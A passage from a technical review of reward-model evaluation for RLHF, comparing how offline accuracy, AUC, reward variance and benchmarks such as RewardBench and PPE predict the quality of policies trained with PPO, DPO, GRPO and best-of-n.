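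The quality of the outputs mattered more than their source. The team sorted several answers to each prompt by true reward, then drew the better and worse output of each pair from chosen parts of the ranking. The most predictive pairs combined a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-n, and a very good answer with a middling one for PPO. PPO changes the policy more, so by the end of training the reward model is mainly scoring good answers. A test that pairs good answers with awful ones therefore leaves out the comparisons that matter most late in a PPO run.

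The correlation also depended on the prompts. Under best-of-n, accuracy on code prompts correlated at 0.72 with the ratio on code prompts, and the equivalent correlation for maths was 0.61. Under PPO these fell to 0.53 for code and 0.15 for maths. Accuracy on safety prompts predicted the maths result better (0.31) than accuracy on maths prompts did. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt affect one another during PPO because they all update the same policy. The weak maths correlation is discouraging for developers who test reward models on maths problems, though the "true" maths reward here came from another language model and not from checking the answer. The PPO correlation also weakened steadily as GPT-4o reworded a larger share of the test prompts.

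With five answers per prompt instead of two, the correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.67 under PPO and from 0.64 to 0.66 under best-of-n. Part of the gain comes from having more data. But when the total number of answers was fixed, adding answers per prompt still generally gave a higher correlation than adding prompts, though the margin shrank as the test set grew. For PPO, the advantage mostly vanished once the team accounted for the human comparisons required, because sorting five answers takes many more than judging one pair.

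They also tried a calibration error, here the gap between the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula assigns to each pair and how often the reward model is right. Its correlation with the ratio was 0.17 under best-of-n and 0.06 under PPO. These results don't support the idea that calibration adds much to ranking, though *SWE-RM* uses a different calibration error, which reads single scores as probabilities.

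### The accuracy paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones. They trained T5 models of three sizes, all small by current standards, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. They treated relevance, factuality and completeness as three tasks, each with its own reward model. To vary accuracy, they saved each reward model at many points during training, which gave accuracies of 0.49 to 0.69 for relevance, 0.64 to 0.77 for factuality and 0.44 to 0.70 for completeness. They then ran PPO, stopping a run if the policy moved too far from its starting point, and scored the results with three further reward models. They report the same pattern for all three tasks and all three model sizes.

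The judges are the main problem. They were right on 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9% of test examples, hardly more than the best reward models used in training. Also, the reward models' accuracy is measured against the dataset's labels, while the judges measure the gain, so a reward model can lose accuracy on the labels and still agree better with the judge. This can't happen in the other experiments in this section, where the same simulated true reward supplies both the labels and the final score.

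The comparison also picks the best result from a large grid of reward models and training lengths. Even if accuracy made no difference, the best result would usually come from a reward model other than the most accurate one, because there are many others. The finding is therefore as consistent with accuracy mattering little within this range as with high accuracy doing harm.

Chen and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting and to how the better reward models' rewards were distributed, but the pattern differs by task. The best-performing reward model gave higher and more variable rewards than the most accurate one for relevance, higher but less variable rewards for factuality, and lower but more variable rewards for completeness. They acknowledge that the study covers one dataset, one family of policies and one reward model architecture.

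### Perfect ranking and slow training

Razin and colleagues designed their experiments to separate accuracy from reward variance. They trained Pythia-2.8B with RLOO on UltraFeedback, a large collection of general prompts, and used ArmoRM as the true reward. Five reward models differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy's own outputs. A sixth was ArmoRM with its scores divided by 1,000 on half of the training prompts, which keeps the ranking of responses to each prompt but removes nearly all the signal from those prompts. For comparison, they also trained the policy directly on the unmodified ArmoRM.

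| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's outputs | Accuracy, UltraFeedback outputs | Place by true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own outputs | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 3 |
| 75% | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 0% | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 6 |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.11 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5 |
| ArmoRM | 0.26 | 1.00 | 1.00 | not ranked |

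The last column gives the order after one pass through the prompts, the only order that fits the team's published rank correlations. Accuracy on the policy's own outputs had a Pearson correlation of −0.28 with the true gain. The correlation was −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback's outputs and 0.83 for reward variance. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

The negative correlations depend heavily on the shrunken ArmoRM, which nobody would use in practice. Without it, the rank correlation between accuracy on the policy's own outputs and the gain is +0.6. Reward variance ranks the remaining five models in the same order as this accuracy does, so they cannot show which of the two properties matters. Accuracy on UltraFeedback's outputs still has a negative rank correlation, −0.3. Five or six reward models are far too few to establish the size of any of these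 correlations, but the shrunken ArmoRM's result doesn't depend on them. Its within-prompt AUC would be 1 for any cut-off, yet it trained the policy much more slowly than several models that misranked a third of the pairs.

For roughly the first two passes, training on one of the imperfect reward models also raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. This may be because only 0.26 of ArmoRM's variance lay within prompts (see the variance column) after the team rescaled each reward to a total variance of 1. The rest came from differences between prompts, which RLOO subtracts. Rescaling probably isn't the full explanation, because the link between variance and progress persisted on a smaller policy when the team equalised the average within-prompt variance instead. Over six passes, however, the policies trained on imperfect reward models levelled off sooner, and some got worse.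 Policies trained on more accurate reward models also usually moved less from the starting policy to reach a given true reward.

In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama-3.2 policies against four public reward models of up to 8 billion parameters, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9. The best reward model differed between policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest RewardBench score but the highest reward variance for every policy. Training against it produced the largest gain in its own score, but not the largest gain in true reward, because it was inaccurate.

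Shang and colleagues tested the related danger of generous partial credit, using rules instead of a stand-in. They asked Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the answer with a verb and making each word begin with the next letter of the alphabet. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. Both rewards have an AUC of 1 because a fully correct answer always scores highest.

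When the policy found one instruction much easier at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one. With the all-or-nothing reward, the policy learned both instructions in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. When the two instructions were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work. For some pairs of instructions, partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so an AUC of 1 is not enough to determine which of the two rewards a developer should choose.

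### Thirteen public reward models and four policies

The largest of these experiments is also by Shang and colleagues. They took 13 public reward models with widely differing scores on RewardBench 2 and trained four policies against each: two instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 models (3 billion and 1 billion parameters), a fine-tuned OLMo 2 model (1 billion) and a Qwen3 base model (1.7 billion). They ran each combination three times, for a total of 156 training runs. Each run used RLOO with four outputs per prompt, a KL coefficient of 0.01 and two passes over 9,808 UltraFeedback prompts. ArmoRM supplied the true reward. They measured accuracy on one pair for each of 500 training prompts, and the gain on ten new outputs for each of those prompts.

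The experiments compared ordinary accuracy with harm-aware accuracy, which does not penalize a misranked pair if the worse output scores below the policy's average. No version had a correlation above 0.4 with the true gain, and some correlations were negative. Weighting pairs by how likely the policy was to write their outputs did not consistently help.

For a developer, the cost of a bad choice may matter more than the correlation. Shang and colleagues measure it by selection regret:

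regret = 100 × (best gain − gain from the chosen reward model) / best gain

Policy regret compares a policy with one trained on the true reward. Selection regret compares the chosen reward model only with the other candidates, so it can be zero even if all of them are poor. The published averages give these figures:

| Policy | Rank correlation: ordinary | Rank correlation: harm-aware | Regret: ordinary | Regret: harm-aware |
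|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3% | 3% |

The most accurate reward model, Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, came sixth, tenth, seventh and ninth out of 13, so choosing by accuracy would have done about as well as picking a middling candidate. Choosing by harm-aware accuracy would have picked the best reward model for both Llama policies, but the eleventh-best for OLMo. For Qwen, the two measures were almost identical. This policy had no instruction tuning, so its own outputs presumably scored below nearly everything in the test pairs, and almost every error still counted under harm-aware accuracy.

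Noise accounts for part of the weak correlation. The 13 accuracies range only from 0.778 to 0.864, and each has a standard error of about 0.017 because it is measured on 500 pairs. On Llama-3.2-3B, nine of the 13 gains lie between 0.268 and 0.290, while repeated runs with one reward model had standard deviations of up to 0.018. Much of the ranking among the middle reward models is therefore uncertain. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.56 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the improvement from harm-aware accuracy is suggestive at best for any single policy.

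Noise does not explain the results of internlm2-1_8b-reward, whose accuracy of 0.828 was near the middle of the field. It was the best of the 13 reward models for OLMo and the worst for the other three policies. Training with it lowered the true reward by 1.9 on Llama-3.2-1B, where the other 12 reward models raised it by 0.35 to 0.46, and by 1.0 on Qwen, where the others raised it by at least 2.0. The drop was not specific to ArmoRM's scoring, because a GPT model that compared answers from before and after training preferred the trained Llama-3.2-1B in only 0.9% of cases. Harm-aware accuracy did not predict the damage either. On another prompt collection, WildChat, this reward model's effect on the same policy varied enormously between runs.

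The GPT judge's win rates also showed that high accuracy does not guarantee a better policy. On Llama-3.2-3B, the policy trained on the most accurate of the 13 reward models had the lowest win rate, at 65%, and the policy trained on the least accurate had the highest, at 77%. The judge scored only one training run per reward model.

### Whether the range of reward models explains the difference

The correlation was 0.61 for PPO in the study by Wen and colleagues and close to zero for most policies in the one by Shang and colleagues. A narrow range of candidates could produce such a gap. If accuracy and gain have a correlation r in a wide group and a straight-line relationship, then in a group whose spread of accuracy is u times as large, the expected correlation is

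r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.64 and a third of the spread, the correlation would fall to 0.27. Wen and colleagues saw something similar when they trained ten reward models on increasing amounts of the same clean data instead of flipping labels. The models' accuracies were closer together, and accuracy predicted best-of-n results much less well.

The additional experiments by Shang and colleagues let us check this explanation on one policy, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with almost the same 13 reward models each time.

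| True reward | Training prompts | Pairs used for accuracy | Range of accuracy | Rank correlation with gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 0.78–0.86 | −0.1 |
| ArmoRM | UltraFeedback | RewardBench 2 | 0.39–0.74 | −0.4 |
| ArmoRM | WildChat | WildChat | 0.74–0.88 | −0.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 0.74–0.90 | 0.8 |

RewardBench 2 scores varied four times as much across the reward models as scores on the UltraFeedback pairs did, but they predicted the gain less well. On OLMo, the rank correlation between RewardBench 2 accuracy and the gain was about −0.9. A wide range of scores therefore isn't enough. The prompts in an offline test need to resemble the training prompts, as the experiments with reworded prompts also suggested.

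Replacing ArmoRM with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model as the stand-in for the true reward had a much larger effect. The correlation rose from −0.1 to 0.8, and the correlation for harm-aware accuracy rose from 0.4 to 0.9. Five of the 13 candidates were other Skywork models from the same series. They produced the five largest gains and had five of the six highest accuracies, most likely because they were trained on similar data and ranked responses similarly to the stand-in. Among the other eight candidates, the correlation was only about 0.5. Neither stand-in is the right one, and a developer whose true reward is a human opinion or a passing test has no reason to expect the correlation found with either.

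This dependence also helps to explain the stronger correlations that Wen and colleagues found. Their ten reward models had the same architecture and training text, and their sets of flipped labels were nested, so the models differed mainly in the amount of label noise. Each stand-in for the true reward came from the same group as the models it was used to evaluate. More noise both lowered a reward model's accuracy and made it worse to train on. Public reward models also differ in their base models, their training data and how far apart they place good and bad answers, and a ranking test measures only some of the effects of these differences.

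## Experiments that judge the trained models by human votes and public benchmarks

A correlation can depend heavily on which reward model is used as the true reward, so experiments in which people or public benchmarks judge the trained policies are more convincing. They also cost more, so they are few and small. In one of the two most detailed experiments, which used DPO, offline scores predicted human votes fairly well, but in the other, which used PPO, a higher score did not lead to a better policy once the score was above a low threshold.

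### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues tested which scores in their PPE benchmark predict how much people like the trained policy. They picked nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores and used each to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Of the 8,000 training prompts, 7,000 came from Chatbot Arena users, 500 from MMLU-Pro and 500 from MATH. The original model generated 16 answers to each prompt, and the DPO pairs for every reward model came from these same 128,000 answers. The rank of the worse answer in each pair was chosen at random but was the same for all nine reward models, so the training data differed only in how the reward models ranked the answers.

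Arena visitors then compared the nine policies and three unmodified Llama models without knowing which was which. Each model took part in about 2,000 comparisons. The team calculated each model's Arena score by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. On the usual scale, a model with a 400-point lead has ten-to-one odds of being preferred. In the table, the mean AUC is averaged over the five benchmarks with automatic checks, and the accuracy is measured on PPE's separate collection of human votes.

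| Reward model | Mean AUC | Accuracy on votes | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.682 | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 0.615 | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.602 | 62.1% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.619 | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.599 | 60.6% | 1189 |
| None (untrained policy) | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.602 | 62.4% | 1176 |
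| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.547 | 56.6% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 0.620 | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 0.605 | 59.3% | 1172 |

The gains were modest. The largest lead over the untrained policy was 38 points, which means winning about 55% of votes. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the untrained one, though the difference is within the margin of error of about 10 points on each score. A developer who picked one of the reward models behind those four policies would have paid for a training run that brought no measurable improvement in human votes.

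### Which offline scores followed the votes

On the benchmarks with automatic checks, AUC and pairwise accuracy correlated more strongly with the Arena scores than the best-of-n summaries did. AUC also did better than the other measures on individual benchmarks, and MATH was the most predictive of the five benchmarks. For the published averages, the Pearson correlation with the Arena score is 0.63 for mean AUC, 0.60 for pairwise accuracy, 0.53 for the peak best-of-n success rate and 0.45 for the rate at n = 32. Accuracy on human votes does slightly better, at 0.71. The paper's conclusion gives a headline figure of 0.77 for the evaluations as a whole.

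Frick and colleagues suggest that the best-of-n summaries did worse because they matter less for DPO, where the policy has no opportunity to find outputs that exploit the reward model. The way they built the pairs may also have contributed. The worse answer in each pair had a random rank, so the training data depended on the whole order of the 16 answers, as AUC does. AUC may not have the same advantage with PPO or GRPO.

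PPE also tests whether a reward model can rank 20 language models in the same order as people do. How well a reward model did this had almost no correlation with the Arena scores. Of the nine reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the language models best, with a Spearman correlation of 0.95, but it was the worst at picking the preferred answer in a single vote, and the policy trained with it was no better than the untrained one. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues therefore suggest using accuracy to choose a reward model for training and rank correlation to choose one for comparing models. Averaging over thousands of votes can rank models correctly even if many individual choices are wrong, but training uses the individual choices.

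Accuracy on votes also has a weakness. A rule that always prefers the longer answer reaches 59.8%, which is higher than three of the nine reward models, yet one of those three, OffsetBias, trained the fourth-best policy. When the team recalculated the Arena scores to remove the effect of length and formatting, every trained policy lost between 2 and 7 points, and the order hardly changed. The correlations for accuracy on votes fell slightly, while those for the checkable benchmarks stayed the same.

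### How far nine reward models can support the result

With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.95. The interval for mean AUC's correlation of 0.63 runs from −0.06 to 0.91, so the data are consistent with no relationship. The differences between AUC, accuracy and the best-of-n summaries are much too small to establish which is best.

That interval also assumes that the team chose the measure in advance, but they compared 25 combinations of benchmark and metric on the checkable tasks and 49 combinations of category and metric on the votes. If all 74 were unrelated to the outcome and independent of one another, at least one would reach 0.77 about 43% of the time. The real figure is lower because many of the measures overlap, but the best of 74 correlations will usually be weaker on a new set of reward models.

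The correlation between AUC and Arena score depends mostly on two reward models. Athene-RM-70B has by far the highest mean AUC and produced the best policy, while Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B has by far the lowest and produced one of the worst. The other seven AUCs lie between 0.599 and 0.620, and among those seven models the correlation is 0.13. The correlation for accuracy on votes depends on the two Athene models, falling from 0.71 to 0.28 without them. Because these two models come from one family, they are not quite independent evidence. Four members of the PPE team also worked on Athene.

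Frick and colleagues chose strong reward models because these are the hardest to tell apart. Such a narrow range of candidates weakens correlations, as the simulated experiments also showed. A wider range would probably have given a higher correlation, but the result would have been less useful to most developers, who have already discarded the obviously poor candidates.

The 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model has a higher mean AUC than the 7-billion-parameter version, but its policy scored lower, at 1173 against 1204, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. The smaller model had an AUC of 0.464 on MBPP-Plus, which means that it tended to score broken programs above working ones. A developer who rejected every candidate with an AUC below 0.5 on code would have discarded the third-best reward model. Arena visitors presumably don't run every program before they vote, which may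 explain why the smaller model still agreed with 63.5% of votes on coding prompts, more than the larger version did.

Nemotron-4-340B is harder to explain. It has a slightly higher mean AUC than InternLM2-7B, but its policy did no better than the untrained one. When people had preferred the shorter of two answers, Nemotron also scored that answer higher 63% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the other eight reward models. Training with Nemotron might therefore have led the policy to write shorter answers than Arena visitors like. But the policy still scored 1170 after the correction for length and formatting, against 1177 for the untrained model, so length is at most a small part of the explanation.

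Sampling error in the votes doesn't explain the exceptions either. Each Arena score has a standard error of about 5 points, while the nine scores have a standard deviation of 17. Variation between training runs might explain them, because the team trained only one policy per reward model and the margins of error cover only the voting.

The experiment's use of DPO is its most important limitation for anyone who plans to use reinforcement learning. The reward model orders a fixed set of answers before training starts and never scores anything the policy writes afterwards, so it can't reward a rare, overrated output that only appears after 1,000 updates. DPO also ignores how far apart the scores are, so low reward variance and a negative mean gap can't harm training. The experiment therefore removes most of the known ways a reward model with a high AUC can fail, yet the correlation between AUC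 and the trained models' results is still moderate and uncertain. The team acknowledges that its results apply to one base model and one training algorithm.

### The weakest category and the negative result for RewardBench

Frick and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's score in its worst category predicts the Arena scores better than its average does. They divided the votes into six overlapping categories, such as hard prompts, coding and maths, and put the scores in each on a common scale. They then summarised each reward model by its lowest category score, its highest, or a quantile in between. For nearly every metric, the correlation with the Arena scores rose as they moved towards the lowest score, and for accuracy it peaked at 0.80.

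Nemotron fits this pattern. It agreed with 61.9% of votes on instruction-following prompts, level with the best InternLM2 result, but with only 57.9% on coding prompts, where only one of the other eight reward models did worse. The team explains this by saying that the policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. That explanation suits PPO better than this experiment, which used DPO, because a policy trained with DPO can't search for such weaknesses. A simpler possibility is that a reward model that is weak in one area supplies bad training pairs there. The difference between 0.80 and 0.77 is meaningless with nine reward models, but the same trend across most of the metrics makes the finding more credible.

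RewardBench did badly in the same test. Among these nine reward models, higher RewardBench scores tended to go with lower Arena scores. This is a good reason not to choose between leading reward models by their RewardBench scores. But the nine were selected partly for their high RewardBench scores and cover only the top of its range, so the result is not evidence that a reward model scoring 60 would train a better policy than one scoring 90.

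### RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-n better than PPO

Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2 on both selection and training. For selection, the Tulu 3 8B SFT model wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks, covering maths, code, factual questions and instruction following. The team calculated how well the model would have done with each of 113 reward models picking its answers. Each reward model's average result had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with its RewardBench 2 score. The 95% interval is narrow, about 0.82 to 0.91, because the test included so many reward models.

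The correlation partly reflects the choice of a weaker model to generate the answers. The team also tried stronger models, but so many of their 16 answers were correct that it made little difference which one a reward model picked. The Ties domain of RewardBench 2, which has several correct answers per question, correlated less with best-of-n. It is the only domain whose score depends on the distances between rewards, which best-of-n ignores.

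They ran PPO training with 17 reward models, always starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT. They had trained all 17 themselves, so they could vary the reward models' base model and training data separately. Each policy's score is its average over nine benchmarks, and the starting policy scored 54.1.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 score | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
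| Tulu base, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same, trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu base, other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct base | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The correlation between the reward models' benchmark scores and the scores of the policies they trained depends on which reward models are included. It is 0.72 over all 17, but falls to 0.21 without the worst reward model, which scored 6.1 and lowered the policy's score to 38.0. Among the 14 that scored at least 49.8, it is −0.72, because the reward models with the highest scores trained the worst policies in that group.

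The first row is the fairest test of accuracy, since the base model and prompts match. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores in that row span 19 points, while the policies' scores span only 1.2. The best policy, at 60.7, came from a reward model that scored 55.6, well below the highest in the row. A model trained with DPO on the same kind of preference data scored 60.3, so most of these runs may have reached the limit of how much that data could improve the policy.

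Each figure is for the best checkpoint the team found across a variety of training settings. This hides over-optimisation, because if a policy improves and then collapses, the table shows only its peak. It can also make poor reward models look less harmful. One that scored 21.9, below the 25% expected from guessing in most domains, left the policy at 54.2, almost exactly where it started. Without benchmark checks during training, a developer might have ended up with a much worse policy.

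### When the reward model and the policy have different base models

Of the 17 reward models, the three built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored highest on RewardBench 2 and in best-of-16 sampling, but with PPO they raised the policy's score by at most 2.3 points. Differences in training data don't explain the small gains, because reward models with a Tulu base trained better policies from the same data. With the Tulu preference collection alone, the reward model with a Llama Instruct base trained a policy that scored 56.4, while those with a Tulu base and unflipped labels reached 59.5 to 60.7. With a combination of two collections, the scores were 54.5 and 55.8 for Llama Instruct and 59.8 to 60.4 for Tulu.

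Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 both start from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their later training. The team used only reward models with the policy's tokenizer, because PPO is complicated to run when the tokenizers differ, so the experiment didn't test a reward model from an unrelated family. The gap remained when they repeated the runs with a weaker KL penalty.

The best-of-16 comparison used answers from the same starting policy, and the Llama-based reward models did best of the 17 at choosing among them. An AUC measured on that policy's outputs would therefore probably have favoured them too, and this offline check would have missed the failure. Something must have gone wrong in how PPO used their scores or after the policy had begun to change.

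Malik and colleagues don't establish the cause. The scores may have varied too little between responses to the same prompt for the policy to learn quickly, which is the failure Razin and colleagues describe. The reward models may also have given inaccurate scores to outputs that became common only later in training. Or PPO's value function may have been at fault, since developers often start it as a copy of the reward model. A developer could check the first explanation before training by computing the reward variance on the policy's outputs.

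The prompts in the reward model's training data also mattered, though less. Two reward models with a Tulu base were trained only on the Skywork preference collection, while PPO used Tulu prompts. Their policies scored 57.0 and 58.5. Another reward model with the same base was trained on both the Skywork and Tulu collections, and its policy scored 60.4.

The team concludes that a reward model must be accurate for training to succeed, but that accuracy is not enough. The second claim is well supported, because the reward model with the highest score trained a policy barely better than the starting one. The evidence for the first claim is weaker. It comes from three reward models that the team had spoiled by flipping labels, and one of those, with a score of 42.0, trained a policy that scored 56.4, as high as the best policy from a Llama-based reward model. An accuracy test can clearly catch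 a badly broken reward model, but the data aren't enough to set a precise minimum score.

They recommend copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model itself. A developer would apply its training data and settings to the model that will become the policy, and add preference pairs on the prompts planned for training. This takes more work than picking the top entry in a public ranking, but in these experiments it would have raised scores by 4 to 6 points.

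### Why the two experiments disagree

In both experiments, offline scores did little to separate good reward models from one another. The seven middling AUCs in the Arena experiment hardly correlated with the votes, and the nine matched reward models in the PPO experiment trained almost equally good policies. Athene-RM-70B had the highest AUC in the Arena experiment and trained the best policy, but the top scorers in the PPO experiment trained some of the worst policies.

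The choice of offline test doesn't explain the difference, because Malik and colleagues also ran PPE on their 17 reward models. Among the 14 decent ones, the PPE scores that had predicted success with DPO correlated negatively with the PPO result. The correlation was −0.72 for accuracy on PPE's checkable tasks, the same as for RewardBench 2, and −0.29 for accuracy on its human votes.

The candidates explain part of the difference. The negative correlation comes from the five reward models with a different base or different prompts. Without them and the three with flipped labels, the relationship is nearly flat. But the Arena experiment also mixed base models, with no obvious harm. InternLM2-7B did well although it isn't from the Llama policy's family, while Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which is, brought no improvement. A mismatch may do harm only when the reward model has to score new outputs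 during training. If so, the difference comes from the algorithm and the candidates together.

The outcome measure probably contributes too. Benchmark scores levelled off near 60, so they may not have reflected differences in style or helpfulness that Arena visitors would notice. The same kind of users who later voted in the Arena experiment also supplied the votes used to calculate offline accuracy and most of the training prompts. Separating these causes would require training with both algorithms on the same reward models, which neither team did.

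Another experiment makes it unlikely that policy-gradient training alone destroys the link between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's results. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) also started from Tulu 3 8B SFT and used 17 reward models, but trained with GRPO. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of RewardBench, explained less than 10% of the variance in the policies' results. Accuracy on CARE, the study's own test of cultural awareness, explained more than 60%, which corresponds to a correlation of at least 0.77. A test that resembles the final evaluation will naturally tend to predict its results better, but a developer who knows what the policy is for can choose such a test.

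### Benchmarks from 2026 that test their own predictions

Two benchmarks published in 2026 include training experiments. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise answers that suit a particular user. Gemini-3-Flash wrote both answers in each of 2,830 pairs, one following the user's known wishes and the other avoiding them. The best model picked the right answer in at most 75.9% of pairs in any subject area.

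They report that their benchmark predicts best-of-n and PPO results better than earlier tests of personalisation, but the rank correlations are low, at 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO. Both values are consistent with a comparison of six reward models, where a rank correlation needs to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The reward models don't normally see the user's profile in this test, so they can succeed only to the extent that the user's wishes match general quality. Human raters did find a difference in general quality. In one subject area, they rated the preferred answers 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others 4.30.

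Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, studied generative reward models, which write out a judgement before choosing between two answers. They compared two such models with nearly identical accuracy on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2 and the PPE votes, where they scored 65.1% and 65.2%. Each was then used to train a Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as the reward model, the policy kept improving on benchmarks, but with RRM-32B its performance collapsed.

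The two reward models differed in the reasons they gave. Lai and colleagues had Gemini-3-Pro compare each written judgement with a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, one of the three benchmarks, RRM-32B chose the right answer 74.7% of the time, but in 59% of those cases its reasons didn't match the reference, for instance because it praised bullet points instead of a sympathetic reply. Only 30.6% of its judgements had both the right answer and matching reasons, compared with 44.5% for Qwen3-14B. Across the reward models they trained with, this stricter score correlated with the policies' results at 0.92 to 0.96, while ordinary accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38.

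A reward model that chooses correctly for a bad reason will misjudge responses once the policy learns to produce the feature it rewards, and accuracy on a fixed set of pairs can't detect that. The result still needs an independent test, because Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches, and it had the best result of all the models on the stricter score. Qwen3-14B is also from the same series as the policy, which may have helped it. The method doesn't work for reward models that return only a number, because they give no reasons to check.

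## Training runs on tasks with right and wrong answers

When a program can check answers, the same check can provide the labels for computing AUC and score the trained policy. The offline test and the final score then measure the same thing, unlike in the experiments with human votes. Among papers on such tasks, *SWE-RM*, by Shum and colleagues, argues most directly that AUC matters for reinforcement learning. Its theoretical argument has gaps, but its training runs provide separate evidence.

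### Two reward models with equal selection gains

Shum and colleagues began with two early reward models for coding agents, A and B. With best-of-n selection, A raised the success rate by 4.7 percentage points and B by 4.5, so the selection results alone gave no reason to prefer either. In reinforcement learning, the policy trained against A improved smoothly, but training against B became unstable and eventually collapsed.

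The team then found that A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's and its expected calibration error (ECE) was about a third as large. They also plotted the scores for eight randomly chosen problems with 32 attempts each. A gave high scores to successful attempts and low scores to failed ones, while B's scores for the two groups overlapped.

This comparison is good evidence that equal best-of-n gains do not guarantee equal training results. It does not isolate the effect of AUC, because A and B also differ in calibration and in three aspects of their training data. Both learned from 20,000 attempts, but A's had a 2:1 ratio of successes to failures and came from several policies and several collections of problems, while B's had a 1:4 ratio and all came from one outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, on one collection.

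Shum and colleagues varied each of these three parts separately in other reward models. The table shows the results on attempts by the stronger of their two coding models.

| Change from A's recipe towards B's | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Successes to failures: 2:1 → 1:4 | 0.755 → 0.742 | 0.121 → 0.299 |
| Attempts by several policies → by Claude only | 0.751 → 0.728 | 0.082 → 0.145 |
| Three collections of problems → one | 0.766 → 0.774 | 0.033 → 0.048 |

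If these effects simply added up, B's AUC would be about 0.03 lower than A's, less than a third of the actual gap. The changes may reinforce one another, or B may have turned out unusually badly for its recipe.

The label ratio affects calibration much more than ranking. A reward model trained mostly on failures tends to predict failure, so its scores are too low for a coding model that solves 67% of its problems. The team trained with Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), whose group baseline removes a uniform shift in scores, so part of the calibration gap between A and B may have had no effect on the policy.

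The AUC gap is also hard to interpret, because it comes from scores pooled across problems, which barely reflect how each reward model ranks answers to the same problem. Best-of-n depends on that ranking, and the two reward models had equal best-of-n results.

Chance could also have contributed to the collapse. The study's evidence is six training curves, two for A and B and four for the comparison described next, and the team reports no repeats with other random seeds. Collapse can vary a lot between seeds. *Checking the Checkers* describes experiments by Li and colleagues in which 5 of 10 runs against the same language-model judge collapsed on maths problems.

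### Four rewards for one coding agent

In their main experiment, Shum and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter policy with four different rewards. One came only from running tests, and another only from the finished SWE-RM reward model. A hybrid reward combined them by adding a bonus or penalty to SWE-RM's score, which lies between 0 and 1:

- score + 1 if the attempt passes the tests
- score if it finishes but fails them
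- score − 0.5 if it does not finish

The fourth reward came from a weaker reward model, separate from B, that the team calls poorly calibrated. Its best-of-n gain was similar to SWE-RM's, but its AUC was lower and its ECE was higher. It was trained on only 5,000 attempts, compared with about 100,000 for SWE-RM, so comparing these two models mixes even more differences than comparing A and B.

On SWE-bench Verified, the policy trained with the hybrid reward solved 54.8% of the problems, and the one trained with tests alone solved 51.8%. The policy trained with SWE-RM alone improved faster at first than the one trained with tests alone but made weaker progress later. The team also tested the four policies on other benchmarks.

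| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
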